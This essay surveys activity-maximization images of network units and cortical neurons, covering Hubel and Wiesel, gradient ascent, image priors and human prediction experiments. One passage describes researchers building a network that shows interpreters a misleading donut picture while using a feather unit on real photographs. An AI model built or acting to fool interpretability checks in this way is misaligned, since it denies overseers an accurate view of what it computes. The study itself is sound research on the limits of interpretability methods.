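# Why activity-maximization images of neurons fail to give intuitively interpretable explanations, in deep networks and in primate cortex

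## What an activity-maximization image is and what it is supposed to explain

Activity maximization is a method for studying a single unit of an artificial network or a single neuron in an animal's visual cortex. A researcher searches for the image that makes that unit or neuron respond as strongly as possible. The search often starts from random noise and ends with a synthetic picture, the activity-maximization image. Machine-learning researchers also call the method activation maximization or feature visualization. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's aim as explaining what a unit is sensitive to in general, whereas other methods explain a network's response to one photograph.

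The picture found by the search is useful if it helps a person work out how a unit's activity depends on the input image. Often it doesn't, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people struggle to make sense of many of these pictures. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the usual reading, that the search can reveal "an image that the neuron is looking for", a picture of its concept. This can't be literally right, because a unit only takes in signals and produces activity.

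### From a cat's neuron to an artificial unit

Neurophysiologists were asking which stimulus a cell prefers long before anyone could ask it of a deep network. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, working at Johns Hopkins, began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. They projected small spots onto the retina, but the cells mostly did not respond. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that one cell had not responded for three or four hours when it suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they pushed a glass slide into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the black dot on the slide. It fired only when the shadow fell within a narrow range of orientations.

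Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, based their account on forty-five cells, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell fired strongly when they showed it a vertical slit of light, 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long, but did not respond to the same slit laid horizontally. They could explain this because they had also mapped the cell's receptive field, the patch of retina where light can influence its firing. Light in a central vertical strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A vertical slit fills the strip and misses the inhibitory regions, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and much of the inhibitory regions, so the effects cancel. The map also explains why a disc of light covering the whole field produced no response. The preferred stimulus alone, a bright vertical slit, would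 not have shown them the inhibitory regions.

Some cells responded too weakly to spots to be mapped with them. For those cells, the two men maximized activity by hand, varying the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until the cell responded clearly.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) asked the question about artificial units in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Researchers could already inspect a network's first layer by displaying each unit's weights as a picture. Deeper units take their input from other units, so their weights do not form a picture. Researchers could instead collect the dataset images that excite a deep unit most, but it is hard to decide how many to keep, what they have in common, or which part of each one matters. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that a unit that responds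 to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched all possible images of a fixed overall magnitude for the one that excited the unit most. They hoped only that this image "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

They tried this on two kinds of small network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 × 12. For third-layer units they ran the search from nine random starting points, and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. When they fed the patterns back in, each one mostly excited its own unit and not the others. Some third-layer patterns resembled digits, and others looked like corners. When they enlarged the natural patches to 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on one pattern.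 They suspected that the method had worked only because the images were so simple, and wrote that it was "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple representation of a higher unit as images grew. They did think that convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across the whole image, might make the approach workable. The enlarged patches had only 400 pixels, while CaffeNet, the classifier in most of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, takes images of 227 × 227, more than 50,000 pixels in three colours.

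### The formula and the search

In its general form the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,]$$

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $f(x)$ is the chosen unit's activity when the network receives that image. The penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image departs from what the researcher will accept. For example, it might add up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalizes speckled images. The weight $\lambda$, zero or greater, sets how much the penalty counts against the activity. "Arg max" means the $x$ that makes the expression in brackets largest, so $x^*$ is an image rather than a number.

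Erhan and colleagues used no penalty term and held the magnitude of the image constant, so the search could not increase the unit's activity simply by raising the contrast. Later researchers added $R$ as an image prior, which favors some images over others. When $\lambda$ is above zero, $x^*$ depends on the researcher's choice of $R$ as well as on the unit.

For an artificial network the standard search is gradient ascent on the pixels:

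1. Keep the network's weights fixed and give every pixel a random value.
2. Pass the image through the network and read off the unit's activity.
3. Calculate the gradient, that is, how much the bracket would rise or fall for a tiny increase in each pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes weight changes during training, gives the activity's part for all pixels in one backward pass.
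4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the bracket: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,(\partial f/\partial x_t - \lambda\,\partial R/\partial x_t)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size.
5. Repeat until the activity stops rising, or until a set number of steps has passed.

The search for an image that maximizes a neuron's activity ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Starting from another image may lead to a different maximum.

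The resulting image explains the unit in one case, when the activity is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and the penalty is $R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$. The gradient of the bracket is then $w - \lambda x$, which is zero at $x^* = w/\lambda$. The image is the unit's own weights up to a scale factor, bright where light raises the activity and dark where light lowers it. From it, one could rank all other images by how strongly they activate the unit. Erhan and colleagues observed the same for first-layer units. Hubel's "simple" cells come fairly close, since he could predict the best stimulus from the map of the receptive field. In deeper layers, the units between the pixels and the target switch on and off as the image changes. The gradient at one image is therefore a poor guide to the gradient at another, and $x^*$ is only one point on a very complicated surface.

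### Why a neuron needs a different search

Erhan and colleagues restricted their method to networks "in which we can compute the above gradients". Those gradients can't be computed for a living neuron, because backpropagation needs the strength of every connection between the pixels and the target, and nobody knows those strengths for a monkey's brain. The experimenter instead has a count of the neuron's spikes, or electrical pulses, after each picture.

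An experimenter could in principle estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel at a time and counting spikes. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, each step would take 10,000 presentations, or more than half an hour at a fifth of a second each, and the estimate would still be poor. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust note in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (2012) that a neuron's firing varies between presentations of the same image, so the experimenter would have to repeat each measurement many times.

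Neuroscientists get around this in two ways. One is a closed-loop search, in which they use the neuron's measured firing to choose the next images, for example with an evolutionary algorithm that recombines the most effective ones. The other is to build a digital twin, a network fitted to predict the neuron's recorded responses, and run gradient ascent on the twin. This is plausible because trained networks predict these neurons rather well. *STSBench*, which introduces a dataset of recordings from monkey visual cortex, credits Yamins and colleagues with finding that networks trained to recognize objects predict activity in a late visual area very well; in later work, early layers matched early areas and late layers matched late ones. A twin still only approximates $f$, so the experimenter has to show the finished image to the animal to learn whether the real neuron also responds strongly.

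### V1, V4, IT and distributed representation

V1 is the first cortical stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, and it is where Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond to oriented bars. Signals run from the retina through the thalamus to V1, then to V2, V4 and IT. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before. V1 contains simple cells and what Hubel called complex cells, which respond about equally to a line of the right orientation anywhere in the receptive field. An activity-maximization image for a complex cell would show a line in one place, and a viewer could easily conclude that the place mattered.

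V4, in the middle of the pathway, contains many neurons that respond to pieces of shape. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports clusters of neurons selective for curves or corners in awake macaques. Other V4 neurons respond best to textures or colour combinations. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the images that most reduced the firing of many V4 neurons were as coherent as those that most increased it. Searching only for images that maximize firing leaves out what suppresses these neurons.

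The inferotemporal cortex (IT), whose posterior part is called PIT, comes last in the sequence of areas. Its neurons are much harder to characterize. DiCarlo and colleagues describe one that researchers tested with 213 pictures of objects. It responded most strongly to a chair, but it also responded strongly to about a tenth of the set, and the effective pictures had no obvious feature in common. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, call IT neurons narrowly tuned to complex conjunctions of features. These descriptions sound like opposites but may be compatible if the same conjunction appears in many different objects. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* treats the hierarchy of areas beyond the earliest stages as still in dispute.

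Broad responses like the chair neuron's are expected in a distributed representation, where many neurons jointly represent a feature and each neuron helps represent many features. The alternative is the "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one person or thing. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that IT uses a distributed code. A simple weighted sum over a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify an object, even after it moves or changes size, while very few single neurons act as detectors for a nameable thing. Artificial networks have mixed units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. If the code is distributed, the image that most activates a neuron may be accurate and still reveal little about what that neuron contributes to recognition.

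### Causes and convincing reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people are often unaware of what influenced their behaviour. In one example, as summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, passers-by judged the quality of several items of clothing. The researchers varied the order of the items, and people heavily favoured whichever one was furthest to the right. They gave all sorts of reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

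A shopper who praises the fabric is giving an intuitive justification, a reason that a person finds convincing on sight, whether or not it matches the causes. The causal explanation involves position, and the evidence comes from an intervention in which moving the garment changes the preference for it. A causal explanation of a unit's or neuron's activity describes which changes to the image or the network would change that activity, and how, so it should support predictions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* proposes a test of this kind. A person who has gained causal insight from the pictures should be able to predict how a unit's activity changes when someone covers part of a photograph, such as a dog's head.

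*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) points out that the causes of a single neural response run back through every upstream neuron and the causes of its activity, so a causal explanation has to select among them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a demanding standard for this selection. The steps of the explanation should match the network's own intermediate steps, not just lead to the same final output. An activity-maximization image contains no steps, so the viewer has to supply them.

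A causal explanation also does not have to be easy to grasp. In *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, Kar and DiCarlo (2023) hold that a model that accurately predicts recognition behaviour for any image is already a potential causal understanding of that behaviour, though they grant that some colleagues want more. They also want more when the question is about mechanism. They imagine a program that perfectly predicts every human report but has no parts that correspond to brain areas, and guess that most neuroscientists would not accept its source code as an explanation of how the brain produces those reports.

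An image can strongly activate a unit without being recognizable to people. Nguyen and colleagues show that running gradient ascent on CaffeNet's output unit for bell peppers, without a prior, produces fine-grained noise. Nobody would recognize a pepper in it, yet it excites the unit strongly and the network classifies it as "bell pepper". The result is sound evidence that the image causes the unit to respond.

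The opposite failure, a clear image that misleads, is harder to notice. Geirhos and colleagues took a unit that responds to feathers in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during activity maximization. The circuit's output unit follows the feather unit when the input is a photograph, but follows a donut unit during activity maximization. The method therefore produces a clear picture of a donut for a unit that ignores donuts in every ordinary photograph. When they altered the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, so the change was almost undetectable from its accuracy. Because they built this network to deceive, it is not evidence of how often ordinary networks behave this way. It does prove that a readable picture can excite a unit and still misrepresent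 what the unit does with normal input.

A successful image establishes only that this input is sufficient, under the conditions of the test, to cause a strong response. The same image may also excite other units. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image optimized for CaffeNet's "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Finding out which parts of the image the response needed requires removing or altering parts and measuring again. To find other inputs that work, researchers have to move away from the optimum. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* does this for artificial units by displaying, next to the best image, the directions in which it can change while the unit keeps responding. Hubel and Wiesel's cell also had to be tested with more than the vertical slit. The disc that lit the whole receptive field produced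 no firing, though someone who had seen only the slit might reasonably have guessed that more light would produce more firing.

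## How noise became readable pictures in InceptionV1

Gradient ascent without a prior usually produces noise, as it did for CaffeNet's bell-pepper unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) encountered the same noise in InceptionV1, found ways to avoid it, and published a picture for every channel of the network in *Feature Visualization*. Many of the pictures show things a viewer can name, such as fur, balls or animal faces. How far the pictures explain the units depends on how the methods for avoiding noise altered the pictures.

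### Why plain gradient ascent ends in noise

For a very small change to the image, the unit's activity changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient at that value. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. If each value changes slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activity, the small increases add up to a large one. The total is the same whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the sum doesn't favour smooth shapes.

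The network's construction also favours fine patterns. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time (a stride of two), and others keep only one value from each small block (pooling). If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels in between fall under one. In the backward pass, the pixels covered twice collect gradient from two places and the rest from one, which leaves a regular grid in the gradient. Olah and colleagues show that these checkerboards build up with each strided or pooling layer. Gradient ascent adds the grid to the image at every step.

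The resulting noise drives the unit strongly. It is high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes over very few pixels, and ordinary photographs contain nothing like it. Olah and colleagues connected it with adversarial examples, which are pictures that the network misclassifies after changes people hardly notice. When they ran the search long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tended to appear as well, but the noise dominated. They wrote that they did not fully understand why the noise forms, but suggested that strides and pooling are an important part of the answer.

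### What each remedy does to the image

Frequency penalties reduce the speckle directly. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from broad to very fine. Penalizing total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, suppresses the fine waves. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. But edges also consist partly of fine waves, so they fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs mainly among pixels of similar value, preserves edges somewhat better.

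Before each step, the researcher randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the search increases the unit's average activity across many versions of the image. Noise that excites the unit only when aligned with the network's grid no longer does so after a one-pixel shift, but a curve or an ear still does. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. This method would also remove fine detail from the picture of a unit that does depend on the exact alignment of that detail.

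Olah and colleagues' main technical contribution was to search over waves in place of pixels. The image becomes

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $z$ lists the adjustable strength of each wave, $w$ multiplies each strength by a fixed factor that is larger for broad waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up into an image. Say the factor is one divided by the frequency. In plain gradient ascent $w$ then enters twice, once in the gradient with respect to $z$ and once in turning $z$ back into an image. A wave ten times finer therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. (With Adam, the optimizer they used, which evens out step sizes, the gap is nearer tenfold.) They also recombined the colour channels, which rise and fall together in photographs, into independent ones.

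This change of coordinates excludes no images and does not move the maxima, but it may lead the search to a different maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it might eventually have reached the same result. On the other hand, the Fourier search produced less noise even without any other noise-reduction method.

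The strongest remedy is to search over the codes of a learned image generator, so that the search can only return images the generator can draw. This gives the most photorealistic results of all, but Olah and colleagues warned that it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

### Causes, correlates and strong priors

When a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, we can't tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues claim that optimization can settle such questions because it separates the causes of the activity from things that merely correlate with them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article on InceptionV1, goes further and claims that every pixel that changed from the starting noise did so because the change made the unit more active.

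That is roughly true of plain gradient ascent, which produces noise, but less true of the methods that produce readable pictures. With a penalty, a pixel can change to match its neighbours better. In a Fourier basis, adjusting one wave alters every pixel, including pixels with no influence on the unit. The 2021 article mentions patterns in its pictures that probably lie outside the region the unit responds to. A generator makes the problem worse. If ears always came with heads in its training photographs, a search for an ear will probably also produce a head. Olah and colleagues describe this trade-off by placing the remedies on a spectrum. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to real use, while strong priors give realistic pictures at the risk of bringing those correlations back. Dataset photographs are at the strong end of the spectrum.

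A single optimized image can also mislead. For unit 143 in the layer called mixed4a, the image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, the added term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and for some units the varied images had no common theme.

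### Offert's objection

Fabian Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, took the same facts as a reason to distrust the pictures' readability. Without regularization the picture is noise, so the prior that makes it readable is already an interpretation. Offert calls a network's internal states "non-concepts", because nothing in human experience corresponds to them and people can describe them only in terms of other things. The picture can therefore only approximate the unit in terms of natural images.

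Offert's example is Gabriel Goh's use of an image generator to visualize open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier for pornography. The images that scored as least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. "Not pornographic" has no particular look, and Goh suspected that Yahoo had trained the classifier with landscapes as negative examples. For Offert, this shows how human bias enters when a positive concept stands in for a non-concept. But the case also counts in favour of the pictures, because they carried information about the network. The generator's prior limited what the images could show, but it allowed many harmless things besides landscapes, and the classifier's scores selected the landscapes. Offert recommends showing many images instead of presenting a single one as the representation of an internal state.

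### Does the prior hide patterns that the unit uses?

Priors can remove features that a unit responds to, as well as artefacts of the search. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth or coarse one on the other. A heavy frequency penalty would erase half of that stimulus. The published pictures kept it, and other evidence supported them. The units responded as predicted to artificial patterns with varied orientation and frequency. Their input weights fell into two clusters on opposite sides, one from units for fine texture and one from units for coarse texture. The odd greens and magentas on the fine side of the pictures probably appeared because the fine-texture inputs respond slightly to those colours. These readable pictures correctly showed what activates the units, though a stronger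 prior could have spoiled them.

There is also good evidence that noise can be informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the training images that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarizes their two main results. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. Networks trained on images without the brittle patterns were harder to fool but less accurate.

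*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a pattern can help with classification without being truly useful, and that a real feature ought to support good representations by itself. This objection matters less here than it does for deciding what counts as a feature of the world, because a unit that depends on a peculiar pattern does so whether or not the pattern is good for anything else. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the more relevant point that some adversarial images exploit only a blind spot of one particular set of weights, and no pattern in the data. The noise in an unregularized picture could contain both patterns from the data and the effects of such blind spots.

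Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, measured this kind of dependence directly. For each class they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5 per cent of the total, that was enough for a network to recognize the class. ResNet18 recognized 66 per cent of the ordinary photographs of window screens, and 94 per cent after they removed all the other frequencies. Such shortcuts are hard to see in the photographs, but most correspond to textures, so they need not be the invisible speckle that priors remove. The experiment also concerns whole classes, not single units of InceptionV1.

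*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that in networks trained to resist adversarial changes, the same kind of search gives recognizable pictures without regularization. Strides and pooling therefore can't be the whole cause of the noise, and some of it reflects what an ordinary network has learned. Regularizing the pictures may also suppress useful features, according to the paper.

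Readable pictures also activate units much less. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the 2017 recipe to the class units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them. The units' output reached 3.22 with the random transformations and 12.4 without them. The readable picture lacks whatever produced the difference. So priors probably both remove artefacts and hide patterns that matter, and nobody can tell how much of each they do for a given unit by looking at its picture.

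### Comparing priors

A defender of the method can reply that every search has a prior. The steepest direction depends on how one measures the distance between two images, and Olah and colleagues show three steepest directions for the same objective that look completely different. Searching over raw pixels uses one of these distance measures. A researcher can't avoid having a prior, but can vary it and see which parts of the picture stay the same.

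In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for still images that maximize the predicted activity of a human brain region selective for faces. They didn't use an image generator, because a face made with one may reflect the generator's training on faces. The predictions came from TRIBE v2, a model of brain scans that takes its input from a 40-layer video transformer. In grey, the search produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines. When they allowed colour, which triples the number of adjustable values, the facial structure remained under a fine pink and teal texture. Predicted activity was 0.339 in grey and 0.343 in colour, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Since the facial structure appeared under both priors and the lack of texture only in grey, the facial structure is safer to attribute to the model.

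The comparison is limited because both versions used a coarse grid of frequencies and a penalty on strong waves, and priors that share a bias will leave out the same things. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face pictures in their main display with the clearest face the method had ever produced. When neuroscientists compared two generators on a single living neuron, the pictures differed.

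### Deeper networks and vision transformers

Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 recipe failed on larger, modern networks, however many transformations they added. They averaged the frequency content of a transformer's pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. Pictures from older networks such as VGG had no such excess.

Their alternative, MACO, writes each wave as $re^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is its strength and the phase $\varphi$ sets where its crests fall. They fix every $r$ at its average over natural images and search only over $\varphi$, because people recognize objects mainly from phase. This prevents an excess of fine detail. Other classifiers recognized the results much more often. VGG16 gave the intended class for 90 per cent of the pictures made from a ResNet, against 20 per cent for the older recipe.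 MACO also helped human participants more than the older recipe did. But before any masking, every picture contains broad and fine waves in the proportions of an average photograph, whatever the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require a picture outside the natural spectrum, which would score worse on their own measures.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got high-frequency noise from a transformer's keys, queries and values, which control how patches exchange information. They got readable pictures from the feed-forward layers, which expand each patch's description from 768 numbers to 3,072. They suspect that the narrower layers pack too many concepts into each number. One feed-forward picture looked like gravel. The photograph that excited the unit most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and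 the unit was active over the pebbles, not the lizard. The optimized picture had therefore isolated what excited the unit, whereas a viewer with only the photograph could easily have guessed "lizard".

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used a Fourier search to generate pictures from three convolutional networks and one transformer. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, and Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that readability falls as networks grow. But the transformer had 86 million parameters and the next largest network had 26 million, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

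Instead of maximizing activity, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activity in several layers has the same distribution as it has for real reference images. For inner units, it weights this activity by its relevance to the target unit, so that grass behind an animal does not end up in the picture of an ear unit. A large transformer assigned the intended class to 99.8 per cent of the class pictures VITAL made for it, compared with 44 per cent of MACO's and 25 per cent of those from the Fourier search. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognized 68 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 65 per cent of real photographs. These are impressive scores for readability, but the references for a class unit are photographs of that class, so the pictures are recognizable partly because of the references. This places the method close to the photographic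 end of Olah and colleagues' spectrum.

Much recent work maximizes directions in a layer's activity instead of single units. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, and then maximize one feature. The methods for suppressing noise have changed little. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes total variation and large pixel values and applies random transformations, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) searches in a Fourier basis. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images, and starts each search from an image made by boosting the target feature. It judges the results by eye, on the grounds that no accepted measure of human interpretability exists.

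Even so, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports that researchers commonly interpret such features by looking at the real images, or parts of images, that activate them most. The paper shows that two features can respond to nearly identical images and regions while representing different properties. It instead shifts the network's internal representation of an image along a feature's direction and decodes the result into a picture, so that a viewer can see what the feature changes. The decoder is also a trained network, so its contribution to the picture needs checking, just as a generator's does.

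## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its pictures?

A viewer who finds a picture readable usually guesses what the unit responds to, such as fur. If the guess is right, the viewer should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Since 2020 several groups have tested people on such predictions, mostly with units of InceptionV1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's prediction accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The subtraction matters because people often predict better than chance without an explanation.

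### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network rather than on its final decisions. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one of those that excite a unit most and one of those that excite it least, and had to pick the one that excites it more. Except in a control condition, they also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. These were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method in some trials and photographs in others. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

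Ten people familiar with such networks worked through 45 units. Without reference images, they performed close to chance (50 per cent). They chose correctly 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline (the margins are two standard errors). With photographs, they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, 3.7 seconds faster on average.

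This comparison is arguably unfair, since the reference photographs look like the test photographs and the synthetic pictures don't. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, and that advocates of synthetic pictures had presented the pictures' independence from natural images as an advantage. That is a good reason to prefer photographs as an aid, but a weaker reason to think they contain more information about the unit, because a participant can match one dog photograph to another by overall resemblance.

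A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other units, varied the reference images. With the full set of eighteen, accuracy was 72 ± 4 per cent for synthetic pictures and 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, which is how publications often present a unit, accuracy was 64 ± 5 per cent for synthetic pictures and 73 ± 4 per cent for photographs. The ten participants with experience of these networks did no better than the thirteen without. In the first experiment, units hand-picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than random ones. So neither inexperienced viewers nor an unlucky choice of units explains the results.

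Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitive they found the synthetic pictures as an explanation of a unit's photographs. The ratings varied very widely between people and averaged close to neutral, even though all three units came from the hand-picked, readable ones.

To find the upper limit of what people can get from units' synthetic pictures, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) asked participants to match five sets of natural images to the pictures. They concluded in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* that the pictures do not explain the units sufficiently.

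The 82 per cent probably overstates what people learn from activity-maximization images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice test on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Such photographs contain almost no information about what excites the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent. But 62 participants scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 46 participants scored 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer. Participants could still reject the test photograph that resembled the least activating images. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study had already said that these images were important to their decisions.

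Knowing what leaves a unit inactive is knowledge about the unit, but it doesn't come from the picture that maximizes activity. Elimination may also explain some of the advantage of photographs, since photographs that leave the unit inactive are easier to compare with a test photograph. It can't explain all of the advantage, which was still nine points when participants saw only one strongly activating image and had no inactive examples to use for elimination.

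### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph disappears

A participant can pass the choice test without knowing what causes the unit's activity. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. A participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs, or to fur, will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car, because eyes, fur and dogs occur together in photographs.

Roland Zimmermann, Judy Borowski and four colleagues designed a test in which different guesses about what excites a unit lead to different answers. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), they took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch of plain colour in a different place. They put one patch where it reduced the unit's activity most and the other where it left the activity highest. Participants had to choose the copy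 that produced the higher activity. If the photograph shows a dog, recognizing that the unit has something to do with dogs doesn't help, because both copies show the same dog. Participants have to know, for example, whether hiding the dog's eyes reduces the activity more than hiding its back.

Predicting the effect of an intervention therefore tests causal understanding, or whether people know which changes to the image would change the unit's activity. Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimized pictures have the advantage of separating the causes of a unit's activity from things that merely accompany them. If this is true, and people can see the separation, optimized pictures should help people more than photographs do on this test, even though they helped less on the previous one.

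The experiment used 18 units, from nine layers of InceptionV1 and two types of branch within each layer. The photographs were 224 pixels wide and the patch was 90, so it covered about a sixth of the image. Of the 323 crowd workers who took part, the analysis included 50 in each of five conditions, after checks on attention and effort. Each worker judged 18 main trials with one kind of aid:

- nine synthetic pictures
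- nine photographs that strongly excite the unit
- five such photographs and four synthetic pictures
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that matters most to the unit
- no reference images

Accuracy was 68 ± 4 per cent with synthetic pictures (67 in the paper's results section), 66 to 67 per cent with the other three aids, and 60 ± 3 per cent with no aid. Every aid was significantly better than none, but the differences between aids were not significant. Zimmermann and Borowski also answered all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Since they had designed the task, the crowd workers' low accuracy can't be explained much by misunderstanding or lack of effort.

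### What a gain of eight points amounts to

By the survey's definition the synthetic pictures have a usefulness of 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. A rough model makes the number easier to grasp. Suppose that a picture either settles a trial or leaves the participant to guess as well as people do with no picture. If it settles a share $k$ of the trials, then

$$k + (1-k) \times 0.60 = 0.68$$

and $k$ is 0.2. On this assumption the pictures settled one trial in five. Photographs, at 66 to 67 per cent, would have settled between 15 and 18 per cent of them.

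The starting point of 60 per cent suggests that people can do fairly well by guessing that a unit responds to whatever is most prominent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area. Both rules ignore which unit is being tested. With nine pictures of the unit's preferred input, people scored only four or five percentage points higher than these rules.

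The gain is evidence that synthetic pictures give people some usable information about causes, but not that they give more than photographs do, which was the claim under test. With margins of 3 to 5 points, either kind of picture could have a small advantage, though a large advantage for synthetic pictures would have shown up.

It is less clear that all the aids contain the same amount of information. Each of the nine blurred photographs showed which patch mattered most, yet people scored no higher with them. Perhaps the hard part is applying what one has learned to a new photograph, in which case the test may not be sensitive enough to detect real differences between aids. Accuracy also tended to rise when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit, so some trials were hard because the two copies affected the unit almost equally.

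Participants' accuracy varied widely between units. It was close to chance or just above it for most units, and clearly below chance for one. It was high for a few, including one that apparently responds to something yellow and black. Participants who saw synthetic pictures also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs, which suggests that synthetic pictures don't clearly show what makes a unit respond.

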